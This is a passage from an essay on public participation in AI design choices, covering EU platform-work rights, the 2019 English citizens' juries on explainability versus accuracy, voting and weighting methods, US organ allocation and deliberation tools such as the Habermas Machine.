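Suppose the hospital finds its night nurses through such an app, and the company behind it wants to rank nurses by how quickly they accept shifts. Article 13 requires the platform to inform and consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to introduce, or substantially change the use of, an automated system that monitors workers or makes decisions about them. The representatives may bring an expert of their choice if they need one to form an opinion. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country concerned, it must pay the expert's costs as long as they are proportionate.

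Article 9 also requires the platform to tell the representatives the main parameters of a decision-making system and their relative importance before using it. They could therefore find out that speed counts for more than experience. But consultation means an exchange of views, so the platform could listen to their objections and rank the nurses by speed anyway.

Other articles leave the platform less choice. Article 7 bans some uses of data, including processing data on workers' emotional state and predicting whether they will exercise their right to bargain collectively. Article 10 requires an evaluation at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or ending its use.

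| Right | Design choices it reaches | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 | Whether and how technology can monitor staff | An arbitration board decides |
| Germany, section 80(3) | None directly, but it pays for advice on AI | The works council can go to court |
| Austria, section 96 | Control systems that affect employees' dignity | The employer may not use the system |
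| Directive, Article 7 | Which data about workers a platform may process | The ban still applies |
| Directive, Article 10 | Systems in use that discriminate or violate rights | The platform must still prevent a repeat |
| Directive, Article 13 | New or substantially changed monitoring and decision systems | The platform decides |

Self-employed nurses would get fewer rights. Article 13 covers representatives of platform workers, meaning people who have or should have an employment relationship. Article 15 gives representatives of other people who work through platforms only certain rights connected with personal data. The directive therefore also requires countries to presume employment where the facts indicate direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise.

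Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that only four did so in time. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as countries that had implemented it, and Haász (2026) also lists Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. In Germany, the upper house of parliament had to ask the government for a draft bill, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers*. EU directives bind governments, and a worker generally cannot enforce one against a private company until national law implements it. In most of the EU, the nurses' representatives would therefore still have to rely on the rights they already had under national law.

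Patients have none of these rights. Klengel (2026) argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that even employees' works councils need standards that apply beyond a single company. Former patients have no workplace, no elected council and no employer to pay for an expert, so they would need a law or contract written for them.

### The case for developer control

Liability is one serious reason for developers to want the final say. If the model harms somebody, the company may have to pay, not the jurors. It would be unfair to make a company answer for a setting that it considered dangerous. The developer should therefore be able to reject an unlawful or unsafe setting, for reasons that an independent reviewer can check. But that does not entitle it to choose between E and F if both are lawful and safe. Liability also protects former patients poorly, because someone whose diagnosis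 leaks through a model may never find out where the leak came from.

Security sometimes requires fast, secret decisions. If the developer discovers a new attack on setting E, it should be able to switch to D overnight without calling a jury, and former patients would want it to. This doesn't justify switching from D to A without asking anyone. An emergency power could cover only changes that reduce exposure, and lapse after a month unless the jury renewed it. Ward patients would lose some explanation in the meantime, but they could get it back.

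The argument from competition is that private training costs money, so a rival that skips it can charge less. Ward patients gain nothing if a careful developer goes out of business. But Maas and Moreno Inglés cite an argument that voluntary ethics commitments create a tragedy of the commons, in which each company does better by opting out even though all would do better by cooperating. If that is right, competition is a reason to bind every developer to the same rule.

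Speed matters most to ward patients, who cannot go elsewhere and may die while a committee debates. This is a strong reason not to delay the model, but only a weak reason to stop patients from choosing the explanation, because the hospital could start with setting D and change it after the jury reports. Setting D misses no more emergencies than A or E and exposes the fewest former patients. Only setting F would have to wait for a new model.

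The hospital can change suppliers when its contract ends, though moving its data and retraining its staff may be expensive. A ward patient in an emergency or a former patient can't make that choice, so the developers' argument that dissatisfied customers are free to leave applies only to the hospital.

Maas and Moreno Inglés go further and argue that people are coerced because medicine, finance and the courts now depend so heavily on AI that they cannot opt out. This answers Himmelreich's claim that AI creates no new coercion and therefore does not justify the heavy burden of democratic participation. "Coercion" is too strong a word for a model that gives a patient a score without ordering her to do anything. But the argument from customers' freedom fails even if we don't call this dependence coercion.

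### Participation without enforceable authority

Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that a developer's power would still be arbitrary even if it accepted all this and promised to follow the jury. They compare it to the power of a benevolent dictator, whose subjects live well but have no guarantee that they always will, though they admit the comparison may seem extreme. This too is a form of domination. After the developer had followed the jury's advice for five years, a new chief executive could stop inviting jurors or adopt only the advice that suited the company, and former patients would have no way to object.

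Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore want "participation teeth", meaning duties that a developer cannot drop when they become inconvenient. They think the AI Act does not go far enough, because its recitals mention involving stakeholders only "when relevant" or "where appropriate". They doubt that a law could list the right participants for every system, since even hospitals in the same country work differently. Instead, they would require each design process to include an independent person or body, trained in stakeholder inclusion, to suggest whom to involve and check what the developer does with their input. Developers would have to disclose that input and show how they used it, and participants could contest the result. Because economic power also depends on who owns the data and computers, they suggest exploring cooperatives and other forms of shared ownership.

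The argument identifies a real defect in voluntary participation but doesn't show that such participation is worthless. A former patient whose record stays private because of a voluntary jury is better off than one whose record leaks. The proposed remedy may also be too weak. Unless the independent person can delay or block a release, the developer can disclose the jury's advice, explain why it ignored that advice and carry on, which is still placation. If she can block a release, she has power over ward patients as well as the developer, and her power will need limits, such as a deadline, a duty to publish her reasons and a way to appeal her decisions.

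The hospital could make the jury's choice a term of its contract without waiting for a new law, and withhold payment until the developer complied. But a contract normally protects only the organisations that sign it, and a hospital under financial pressure might waive the term in return for a discount. Naming the former patients' association as a party that can enforce the term would prevent the hospital from trading it away.

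### When refusing to take part is reasonable

People who doubt that a procedure can change anything may prefer to stay away. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, warn that companies can use the results of participation for their own benefit, as Maas and Moreno Inglés recount. For example, a former patient on the jury that voted 15 to 3 could find her photograph in an advertisement for setting A. Refusing to take part is reasonable when the organiser has already decided, or when it will treat attendance as approval whatever participants say. It is also reasonable for someone who thinks the hospital should not use the model at all, if the agenda excludes that answer.

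Refusal worked in Philadelphia because the city wanted the community leaders' endorsement and feared a protest. An individual juror has much less leverage, since the hospital can draw a replacement from the lottery. If both jurors with sensitive conditions walked out, the other 16 might find it easier to choose setting A. An association that could go to court, organise a protest or persuade the press would give up less by refusing.

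As a middle course, the association could ask the hospital to state in writing who controls each of the six points, and agree to take part only if the jury can reject every setting and publish a dissent. A refusal would give the association evidence to show other patients. If the hospital agrees and keeps its word, a former patient who stays away out of general distrust has a weaker complaint about the result, though she can still object if the jury ignored her interests.

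## Citizens' juries that weighed explanation against accuracy

A former patients' association that agrees to join the hospital's jury will want some idea of what the jury might choose. The closest precedent is a pair of citizens' juries that met in England in February 2019 to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. Nobody asked them about privacy, so their answers only partly apply to the hospital.

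The UK government had asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to work with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, on guidance for explaining AI decisions. According to its report *Project explAIn* (2019), the ICO thought surveys and focus groups were less useful than juries for such a complex subject, so it commissioned the juries jointly with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester.

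### Five days in Coventry and Manchester

One jury met in Coventry and the other in Manchester, each with 18 members and the same five-day programme. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied and that 32 of the 36 jurors came through a job website. The organisers chose jurors to match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and tried to match national survey results on how comfortable people were with fully automated decisions. They excluded anyone with expert knowledge or a special interest, and paid each juror £500 plus £25 for expenses.

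Almost all of the jurors had answered an advert, and people who never visit job websites had little chance of being selected. The Jefferson Center, which helped design and run the juries, describes the recruitment as random selection, but that overstates how random it was.

Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias. During the first two days, one witness described the trade-off and another covered the law. Two more then argued opposite cases, Andre Freitas for accuracy and Alan Winfield for explanation. On the next two days, the jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme instead of being prosecuted.

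Each scenario offered the same three systems. An expert system, which follows explicit rules, was right 75 per cent of the time, and anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right 85 per cent of the time, about as often as a human expert, and could show which factors mattered but not how. A deep learning system was right 95 per cent of the time but gave no explanation. After discussing the systems in small groups, the jurors voted anonymously and could give up to three reasons for their choice.

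| Scenario | Full explanation, 75% accurate | Partial explanation, 85% accurate | No explanation, 95% accurate | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

The unexplained system won 86 per cent of the votes for stroke and 92 per cent for kidney transplants, but only 25 per cent for recruitment and 22 per cent for criminal justice.

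### Why the jurors voted as they did

In the stroke scenario, jurors wanted a fast and correct diagnosis, and several noted that doctors don't usually explain how they reached one. In the kidney scenario, one group compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but "not which order the balls come up". A few jurors wanted some explanation in the medical cases, because it might help a patient avoid a second stroke or improve her chances of getting a kidney.

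Accuracy mattered less in recruitment because jurors doubted that there was always one best person for a job. A rejected applicant could also use feedback to do better next time. Criminal justice produced the most heated discussion. Many jurors doubted that software could judge something as complicated as whether a person will reoffend, and they wanted reasons that the offender could discuss with the police. Others argued that police officers have biases too, and that an AI system might correct them.

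Jurors seem to have valued explanations mainly when someone could use them. They also used human practice as their standard. The ICO reports that only one juror wanted AI systems to explain decisions that a human would not normally explain, and that nobody thought an explanation was necessary in every context.

The hospital's patients may still need explanations even though the ward model is medical. A ward patient who learns that her score depends on a heart condition she never had can ask the hospital to correct her record, and in that respect she is more like a rejected job applicant than a stroke patient on a trolley.

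The two cities agreed closely except on recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the partial explanation, so the overall majority for that system came from Coventry. Both juries had the same facilitators and materials, so the difference could be due to chance, to who was on each jury, or to one persuasive member. Jurors who spend a week together influence one another, which makes the study closer to two observations than to 36. The medical results are more convincing because both juries reached them separately. The hospital would be unwise to rely on a single jury for a question like recruitment.

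### Problems with the design

The organisers made up the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice. Some experts, including some who spoke to the ICO, call this a false choice because highly accurate systems can also be explained. Van der Veer and colleagues also accept that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. The ICO admits that the materials arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out how robust the systems were.

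The size of the accuracy gap also matters. With a gap of ten percentage points, choosing the unexplained system over the partly explained one means that ten patients lose a partial explanation for each additional correct decision. If the gap had been one percentage point, the number would have been 100. Some of the 31 jurors who chose the unexplained system for stroke might then have switched, but the votes can't show how many.

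The figures also did not account for people using explanations to catch mistakes. In 100 cases, the partly explained system makes 15 mistakes and the unexplained system makes five. If people used the partial explanations to catch ten of the 15, the two systems would be equally accurate, as long as nobody caught any of the unexplained system's mistakes. Doctors treating strokes are unlikely to catch that many because they have very little time, but job applicants with a week to appeal quite possibly could.

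The questions may have encouraged jurors to think about the majority who would get a correct decision. The ICO raises this problem itself, and some participants in its later meetings with industry doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. The choice of witnesses may also explain some of the difference between medicine and the other fields. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems on other people.

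The ICO and the research centre helped write the scenarios. The ICO had no obvious reason to want a vote against explanations, since it was writing guidance on how to provide them. The team also kept the people who designed and ran the juries out of the analysis of jurors' reasons, though one of them counted the votes. The commissioners' control over the question seems more important. Jurors could not add a fourth system, and the published results show no option to reject all three.

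The organisers drew the jurors from the public and did not select them for experience of such systems. Anyone can imagine having a stroke, but a juror who has never been in trouble with the police may find it easier to imagine being a victim of crime than an offender. One Coventry juror favoured the unexplained system in the criminal justice scenario because it would lower the risk to the public. A jury of former offenders might have weighed the same facts differently.

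Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a general legal right to an explanation may not match what citizens want, and that rules should vary by field. The votes support the second point better than the first. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) defends requirements for explanation partly on grounds of procedural justice, the fairness of the decision process. If that argument is right, a hospital may owe a patient reasons even if most jurors would willingly do without them.

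### A different reading of the votes

McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examines the juries using the idea of ambivalence and disputes the official account that they had clear preferences. McGrath introduces additional measures and other possible forms of explanation, and argues that the findings might have been different.

The published votes give this reading some support. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors called an explanation at least fairly important, but only three chose a system that offered one, so at least ten voted for a system without it. These jurors may have cared about explanations but wanted accuracy more. If the hospital reported only that 92 per cent had chosen the unexplained system, its managers might not look for a cheap way to give patients some explanation.

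Despite some ambivalence, most jurors chose accuracy when they had to choose, apparently without much regret. Only four of the 36 said the lack of an explanation in the kidney scenario would matter quite a lot or very much.

### What people say without deliberating

Many people prefer accuracy even without five days of discussion. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven online studies with 2,475 people in total. In representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom, people gave understandable AI an average importance rating of about 3.7 out of 5 across many applications. They rated it higher when a decision had serious consequences or involved scarce resources, such as limited vaccines.

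The researchers then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants favoured accuracy, and they favoured it more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made them want explanations. These shifts were tiny when each person saw only one version of a scenario, at 0.06 of a standard deviation for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of avoiding mistakes may have made it more attractive.

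They worry that people will give up understanding in the cases where unexpected failures do the most damage. They also mention officials who blamed a "very complex algorithm" when administrators got Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers, although it was a fairly simple formula written by hand. Officials can make this kind of excuse more easily when the public readily accepts unexplained systems.

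High stakes cannot fully explain the juries' votes, because prosecution is serious too and most jurors still wanted explanations there. The slider studies did not include criminal justice, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it.

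A more recent experiment resembles the juries more closely. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), asked 468 people online to choose a system as if they were going to deploy it. The systems had the same accuracy levels as those in the juries and offered full, partial or no transparency. Each participant considered either medicine, hiring, credit or criminal justice. Half saw accuracy rates, such as 95 per cent, and half saw the equivalent error rates, such as 5 per cent.

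The researchers expected people who read about errors to favour the most accurate system, but the wording had no significant effect on which system people chose. But those who read about accuracy trusted the system they chose more and considered it more competent. An organiser could exploit this to make jurors more comfortable with a system without changing their votes. The experiment does not resolve the ICO's concern about framing, because reading "5 per cent errors" is different from imagining yourself as one of the five people in every hundred affected.

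As in the juries, people in the medical group were more likely to favour accuracy than those in the other groups, but the preference was much weaker. Hunsicker and colleagues' statistical model implies that about 36 to 50 per cent of the medical group chose the most accurate system, depending on the other conditions, compared with 86 and 92 per cent in the juries.

### What deliberation may have added

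Too much else differed between the juries and the online study to attribute this gap to deliberation. The online participants spent an average of seven minutes on the study, heard no witnesses and chose a system for diagnosing an eye disease, which is less urgent than a stroke. They also played the part of a deployer, and they answered several years after the juries, when people knew much more about AI, which one Coventry juror had thought of as "something in films".

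The 2019 juries alone can't show whether jurors changed their views. The organisers asked about attitudes to automation when they selected jurors, but van der Veer and colleagues report no vote on the four scenarios from before the discussions. According to the Health eResearch Centre (2016), two earlier juries of 17 people in Manchester each spent three days on how far patients should control access to their records, and the organisers polled them at the start and the end. Digital Health's *Citizens’ juries back opt-out for health data* reports that many sceptics moved towards sharing data when it served the public interest, with proper controls and limits. Their shift might have come from the witnesses, the discussion or three days of thinking about the question.

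To separate the effect of hearing witnesses from the effect of deliberating, researchers would have to randomly assign people to three groups. One would answer straight away, another would hear the witnesses and then answer alone, and the last would hear the witnesses and deliberate before answering. None of the studies described here did this for explanation and accuracy.

The juries' clearest contribution was their reasons, which can show what would change someone's mind in a way that a position on a slider can't. For example, a juror who says that kidney patients can't alter the factors in a match also indicates that she would want an explanation if they could. Surveys can ask for reasons too, but few people can give a good one about random forests after seven minutes.

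### When the cost falls on someone else

In the 2019 scenarios, a patient who accepted a less accurate system received an explanation in return. The mistakes would harm only some patients, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so everyone faced the same odds. A juror could therefore ask which system she would want if she were the patient. That question doesn't work for the trade-off between explanation and privacy, because the ward patient gets the explanation while the former patient bears the privacy risk, and the hospital already knows who is in each group.

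The kidney scenario came a little closer to this. Several jurors pointed out that a bad match wastes a kidney that could have helped another patient. They could evidently take an absent person into account, but accuracy served both that patient and the recipient, so the jurors did not have to choose between them.

The jurors rarely voted to give up accuracy in medicine, so a jury would probably need strong reasons to choose setting F, the privately trained model that misses four more emergencies in every hundred than setting E. But the jurors had refused to give up accuracy for an explanation to the patient, and they might feel differently about doing so to protect someone else.

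The choice between D and E is harder to predict. Jurors may choose D if they consider medical explanations a minor benefit and see little reason to expose anyone for them. They may choose E if they picture themselves as patients on the ward rather than as people in the old records. Neither the juries nor the surveys show how many explanations people think justify one exposure. In the ICO's project, the issue came up only at three meetings with industry in March 2019, after the juries had finished. Participants warned that a detailed explanation might have to include other people's personal data.

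### The juries on pandemic data

Three later juries considered privacy directly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK government set aside the usual duty of confidentiality so that organisations could share patient records for the response, with little public consultation. In spring 2021, 54 jurors met online for 36 hours over eight days to consider three of the resulting data schemes. One scheme had added medical details to the shared records of more than 50 million people in England without their explicit consent, probably including most of the jurors.

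Laverty, Jones and colleagues (2024) observed the small-group discussions and reported on them in *The power and promise of transparency*. The jurors largely supported the schemes, but none thought the schemes should continue indefinitely without scrutiny. They wanted to know which companies were involved, who could see the records, and what would happen to the data after the emergency. The hospital might likewise find that some people who ask for "more explanation" mainly want to know what the developer is doing with their records.

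Jurors recognised that they were weighing a benefit to society against individual privacy, and that other people might not accept what they accepted themselves. One juror in Greater Manchester guessed that 1 per cent of people would be unhappy, which would be 600 of the people in the hospital's training data.

Some jurors found it hard to object at all. A Sussex juror said that criticising the rushed process made you look as if you didn't care that people were dying, and others feared being called conspiracy theorists. The hospital's jury could have the same problem. After a ward patient has described nearly dying, a former patient may feel petty for worrying about her psychiatric record. The facilitator should explain early on that choosing D over E would not make the model miss any more emergencies.

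The jurors' support for sharing data in a pandemic is weak evidence that they would compromise former patients' privacy for the sake of explanations, because they stood to benefit much more from the pandemic response than from an explanation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022) drew on other citizens' juries for its seven principles on pandemic data. These include both transparency and the protection of personal freedoms, which leaves open what to do when an explanation given to one person threatens another's privacy.

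More recent deliberations have not tested that conflict either. *Citizens provide their views on the use of personal health data* (International Journal of Population Data Science, 2024) reports that participants in British Columbia said researchers should consider seeking informed consent when they use genetic data, and asked for continuing public involvement. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) explores whether citizens' juries could be an alternative to expert-led AI ethics, which often excludes the people algorithms affect.

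The hospital's jury would therefore be doing something new, and the hospital could design it to produce better evidence than the earlier juries did. It could hold a secret ballot before the first witness speaks, in addition to those before and after the discussion. Before the final vote, each juror could spend an hour considering the case of a ward patient with a wrong score and another hour considering that of a former patient whose diagnosis had become known. If many votes changed after that, the hospital would know that its result depended heavily on whose position the jurors had been imagining.

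## Turning many judgments into one design setting

After the hospital's 18 jurors vote, someone has to turn their choices into one setting, and the winner can depend on the counting method. In the 2019 English juries' votes on criminal justice, for example, 15 jurors chose the fully explained but least accurate system, 13 chose the partly explained one, and 8 chose the unexplained but most accurate one.

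### How the counting rule can pick the winner

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins, so the fully explained system wins with 15 of the 36 votes, even though the other 21 jurors all wanted something more accurate. A different rule compares the options two at a time and picks the one that beats each of the others.

The jurors gave only their first choices, so applying this rule requires an assumption about the rest of their rankings. One such assumption is that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Here the options run from the most explanation to the most accuracy. Under this assumption, everyone who chose one of the extremes would rank the partly explained system second, and it would beat the fully explained system by 21 votes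 to 15 and the unexplained one by 28 to 8.

The assumption could be wrong. A juror might think a partial explanation is the worst choice, because it lowers accuracy by ten percentage points and still gives an offender too little detail to make a challenge. If three of the eight jurors who chose the unexplained system thought so, the partly and fully explained systems would tie at 18 votes each, and if four did, the fully explained system would win.

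Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no option that beats all the others. Suppose one hospital juror ranks the settings A, E, D and another ranks them E, D, A. A third ranks them D, A, E, because she thinks that if the hospital is going to expose anyone, it should at least give patients the fullest explanation. A beats E, E beats D and D beats A, each by two votes to one. A chair who wanted E could hold the vote between D and A first, then put the winner against E.

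The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences rule out such cycles. Deliberation may help produce these preferences. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) found that people's rankings were generally closer to single-peaked after deliberative polls than before, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants could still disagree on the answer as long as they saw the question in the same terms, such as more explanation against more privacy.

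Few people have firm views on explanation settings, so the hospital's jury might show the same effect. Setting F makes this less likely because it adds missed emergencies as a consideration, so it doesn't fit on a line between explanation and privacy. The hospital should collect full rankings from its jurors to check whether the effect occurs.

### Choosing a number

Some design choices are numbers, such as the privacy loss, ε. Suppose five jurors want values of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 8. The average is 2.9 and the median, the middle value, is 2.

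Averaging rewards exaggeration. If the juror who wants 8 asks for 33.5 instead, the average rises to exactly 8. The others could respond by asking for values near zero, and the result would then depend on who exaggerated most. The median stays at 2 whether she asks for 8 or 800. She could change it only by asking for less than 2, which would move it further from what she wants. If preferences are single-peaked, nobody can gain under the median by misstating her ideal value.

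The same problem arises when a procedure adds up how strongly people feel. The Habermas Machine is an AI system that writes statements for groups, and its team's paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, gives this problem as a reason to count rankings instead. The disadvantage is that a woman who would lose her job if her diagnosis leaked moves the median no more than someone with a mild preference.

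The hospital could tilt the rule towards privacy by adding fixed ballots, which the economist Hervé Moulin analysed in 1980. With two extra ballots at zero, the middle of the seven values is 1. Adding these ballots has the same effect as requiring four of the five jurors to support any increase in ε, and jurors still have no reason to exaggerate.

Most jurors would struggle to name an ideal ε, so the hospital could ask them how certain an observer should be able to become, at most, and convert their answers to ε. It should not take a separate median for every feature, though, because the medians for ε, detail and missed emergencies might together describe a model that nobody can build.

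### When the reasons and the conclusion disagree

A jury may also vote on reasons. Suppose three jurors agree that the hospital should restrict explanations if detailed ones put former patients at real risk and preventing that risk matters more than helping ward patients understand their scores.

| | Is the risk real? | Does preventing it matter more? | Restrict explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
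| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each juror's judgments are consistent, a majority can accept both reasons for a restriction but reject the restriction itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified it in courts with several judges. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit later proved that no voting rule that treats all people alike and all propositions alike can guarantee consistent results.

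If the hospital lets the votes on reasons decide, it can publish a coherent justification and apply it to similar cases, but it would impose a restriction that two of the three jurors oppose. Juror 2 could also block the restriction by pretending to doubt the risk. If the vote on the conclusion decides, the jurors get the result most of them want, but the hospital can't publish reasons for it that a majority accepts.

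This example has a better solution, because whether the risk is real is a factual question. The jurors could have the model tested and agree to rely on the result. If the tests confirm the risk, Juror 3 will support the restriction, which then passes by two votes to one. If they don't, nobody will support it. A dilemma between two value judgements would be harder to resolve.

### Weighing the criteria in pairs

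Jurors can also vote on how much each criterion matters and let a formula pick the setting. The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, gets these weights by asking people to compare two criteria at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a juror says that catching emergencies is three times as important as privacy and five times as important as explanation, and that privacy is twice as important as explanation:

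| | Emergencies | Privacy | Explanation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 1 | 3 | 5 | 65% |
| Privacy | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 23% |
| Explanation | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 12% |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root, and divides each root by the sum of the roots. The juror's answers are slightly inconsistent, since three times two is six and she said five. The method allows small inconsistencies and flags large ones. For a group, the analyst can first take the geometric mean of everyone's answers to each comparison.

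The next step is to score the settings. One way is to give, on each criterion, 0 to the worst setting on the list, 1 to the best, and proportional scores to those in between. With this juror's weights, E scores highest at 0.94, followed by D at 0.88, A at 0.77 and F at about 0.3.

Suppose the hospital withdraws setting A, which would not have won. D still scores 0.88, but E falls to 0.77 and loses to D. With A on the list, privacy ranged from 40 exposures in 10,000 down to one, and the difference between E and D was a small part of that range, but without A that difference is the whole range. The juror said that privacy was twice as important as explanation, but nobody asked her what amounts of privacy and explanation she was comparing. The management scientists Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that Saaty's own scoring method can reverse rankings in a similar way.

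The hospital can avoid this by asking about specific changes, such as whether cutting exposures from four in 10,000 to one in 10,000 matters more than raising the share of patients who understand their scores from 20 to 60 per cent. That is close to asking which setting she prefers. With only four settings, the hospital might as well ask that directly and skip the weights.

### Organ allocation in the United States

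Weights are more useful when an algorithm has to rank thousands of people. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for matching donated organs to patients. Its older rules sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. OPTN (2020) describes a plan to replace these classes with a single score based on all of a patient's characteristics. In August 2020, OPTN asked the transplant community to help set priorities using the analytic hierarchy process.

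For lung allocation, which came first, participants compared two attributes at a time, and their answers informed the weights, according to OPTN (2021). They could also change the weights in a simulator and see how the order of patients changed. UNOS, the organisation that ran the network, used thousands of past matches to work out the priorities implicit in the existing policy. The committee could then compare these with the priorities participants stated.

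In *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), the economist Alvin Roth, who helped design kidney exchanges, objected to deriving priorities from focus groups of interested parties, using a process that aggregates opinions but cannot integrate the different aspects they are evaluating. The lung score came into use in 2023. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early analyses found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. These results favor the score but are little evidence of how well the weighting exercise worked, because removing the hard boundaries might have helped whatever the weights were.

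The body that controls a score can change the weights a community has set, as OPTN's board has since done. In November 2025, it voted to move points from height, antibody levels and blood type, which can make a suitable lung harder to find, to "placement efficiency", according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation*. A public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* puts the shift at five points and says the board wanted to address allocation out of sequence, in which an organ goes to someone further down the list. The Lung Transplant Foundation, which opposes the change, says it took effect in May 2026 despite unanimous opposition from the medical experts on the lung committee. The board used an emergency procedure that puts public comment after the decision, and OPTN took comments from 20 May to 3 July 2026.

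For kidneys, OPTN ran a similar weighting exercise in early 2022. Researchers have also cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes how they simulated 50,000 policies and highlighted four that balanced the objectives differently. Committee members could explore the results on a website and compare each policy's predicted effects on patients, which are easier to judge than the importance of "equity" in the abstract.

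In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how patients, surgeons, data analysts and officials negotiated an earlier reform of kidney allocation between 2004 and 2014. Older patients objected to a proposal that would have favoured those likely to gain the most years of life from a transplant. Under the compromise, the best fifth of kidneys go first to the fifth of patients whom doctors expect to live longest after a transplant, while waiting time counts for much more in allocating the rest. Robinson concludes that "People were heard." But a hospital can't spend ten years choosing an explanation setting, and the old rules still applied to patients who needed a kidney during the negotiations.

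### Models that vote for people

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried to capture each person's own rule for allocating donations. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff disagreed about which organisation should get each donation, since the nearest might not be the neediest.

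Each participant repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, and software learned a model from those choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then pick the model or the rule, whichever represented them better. When a donation arrived, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and recipients received more points the higher they ranked, a method called the Borda count. A staff member then saw the recipients with the most points. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the charity's staff the most weight.

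This approach suits a charity that makes the same kind of decision every day and cannot call a meeting each time. The hospital is choosing one setting for everybody, so it can ask the jurors directly. Using a model that still produced a juror's old vote after she had changed her mind would also defeat much of the purpose of deliberation.

### The Habermas Machine

Newer systems use large language models to help a group agree on a text. The best known is the Habermas Machine, built mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works in groups of about five people:

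1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the drafts that do best.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
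5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank them again.
6. Finally, the participants choose between the winning statements from the two rounds.

The elections use a counting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Under plurality voting, if the hospital offered its jurors two versions of setting A, supporters of A might divide their votes between them and lose.

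The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of human mediators. The mediators were participants whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. The groups preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority view. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system would beat a skilled facilitator.

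Discussion through the system also increased agreement within groups. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. There was no such change in a comparison where people only read and rated one another's opinions.

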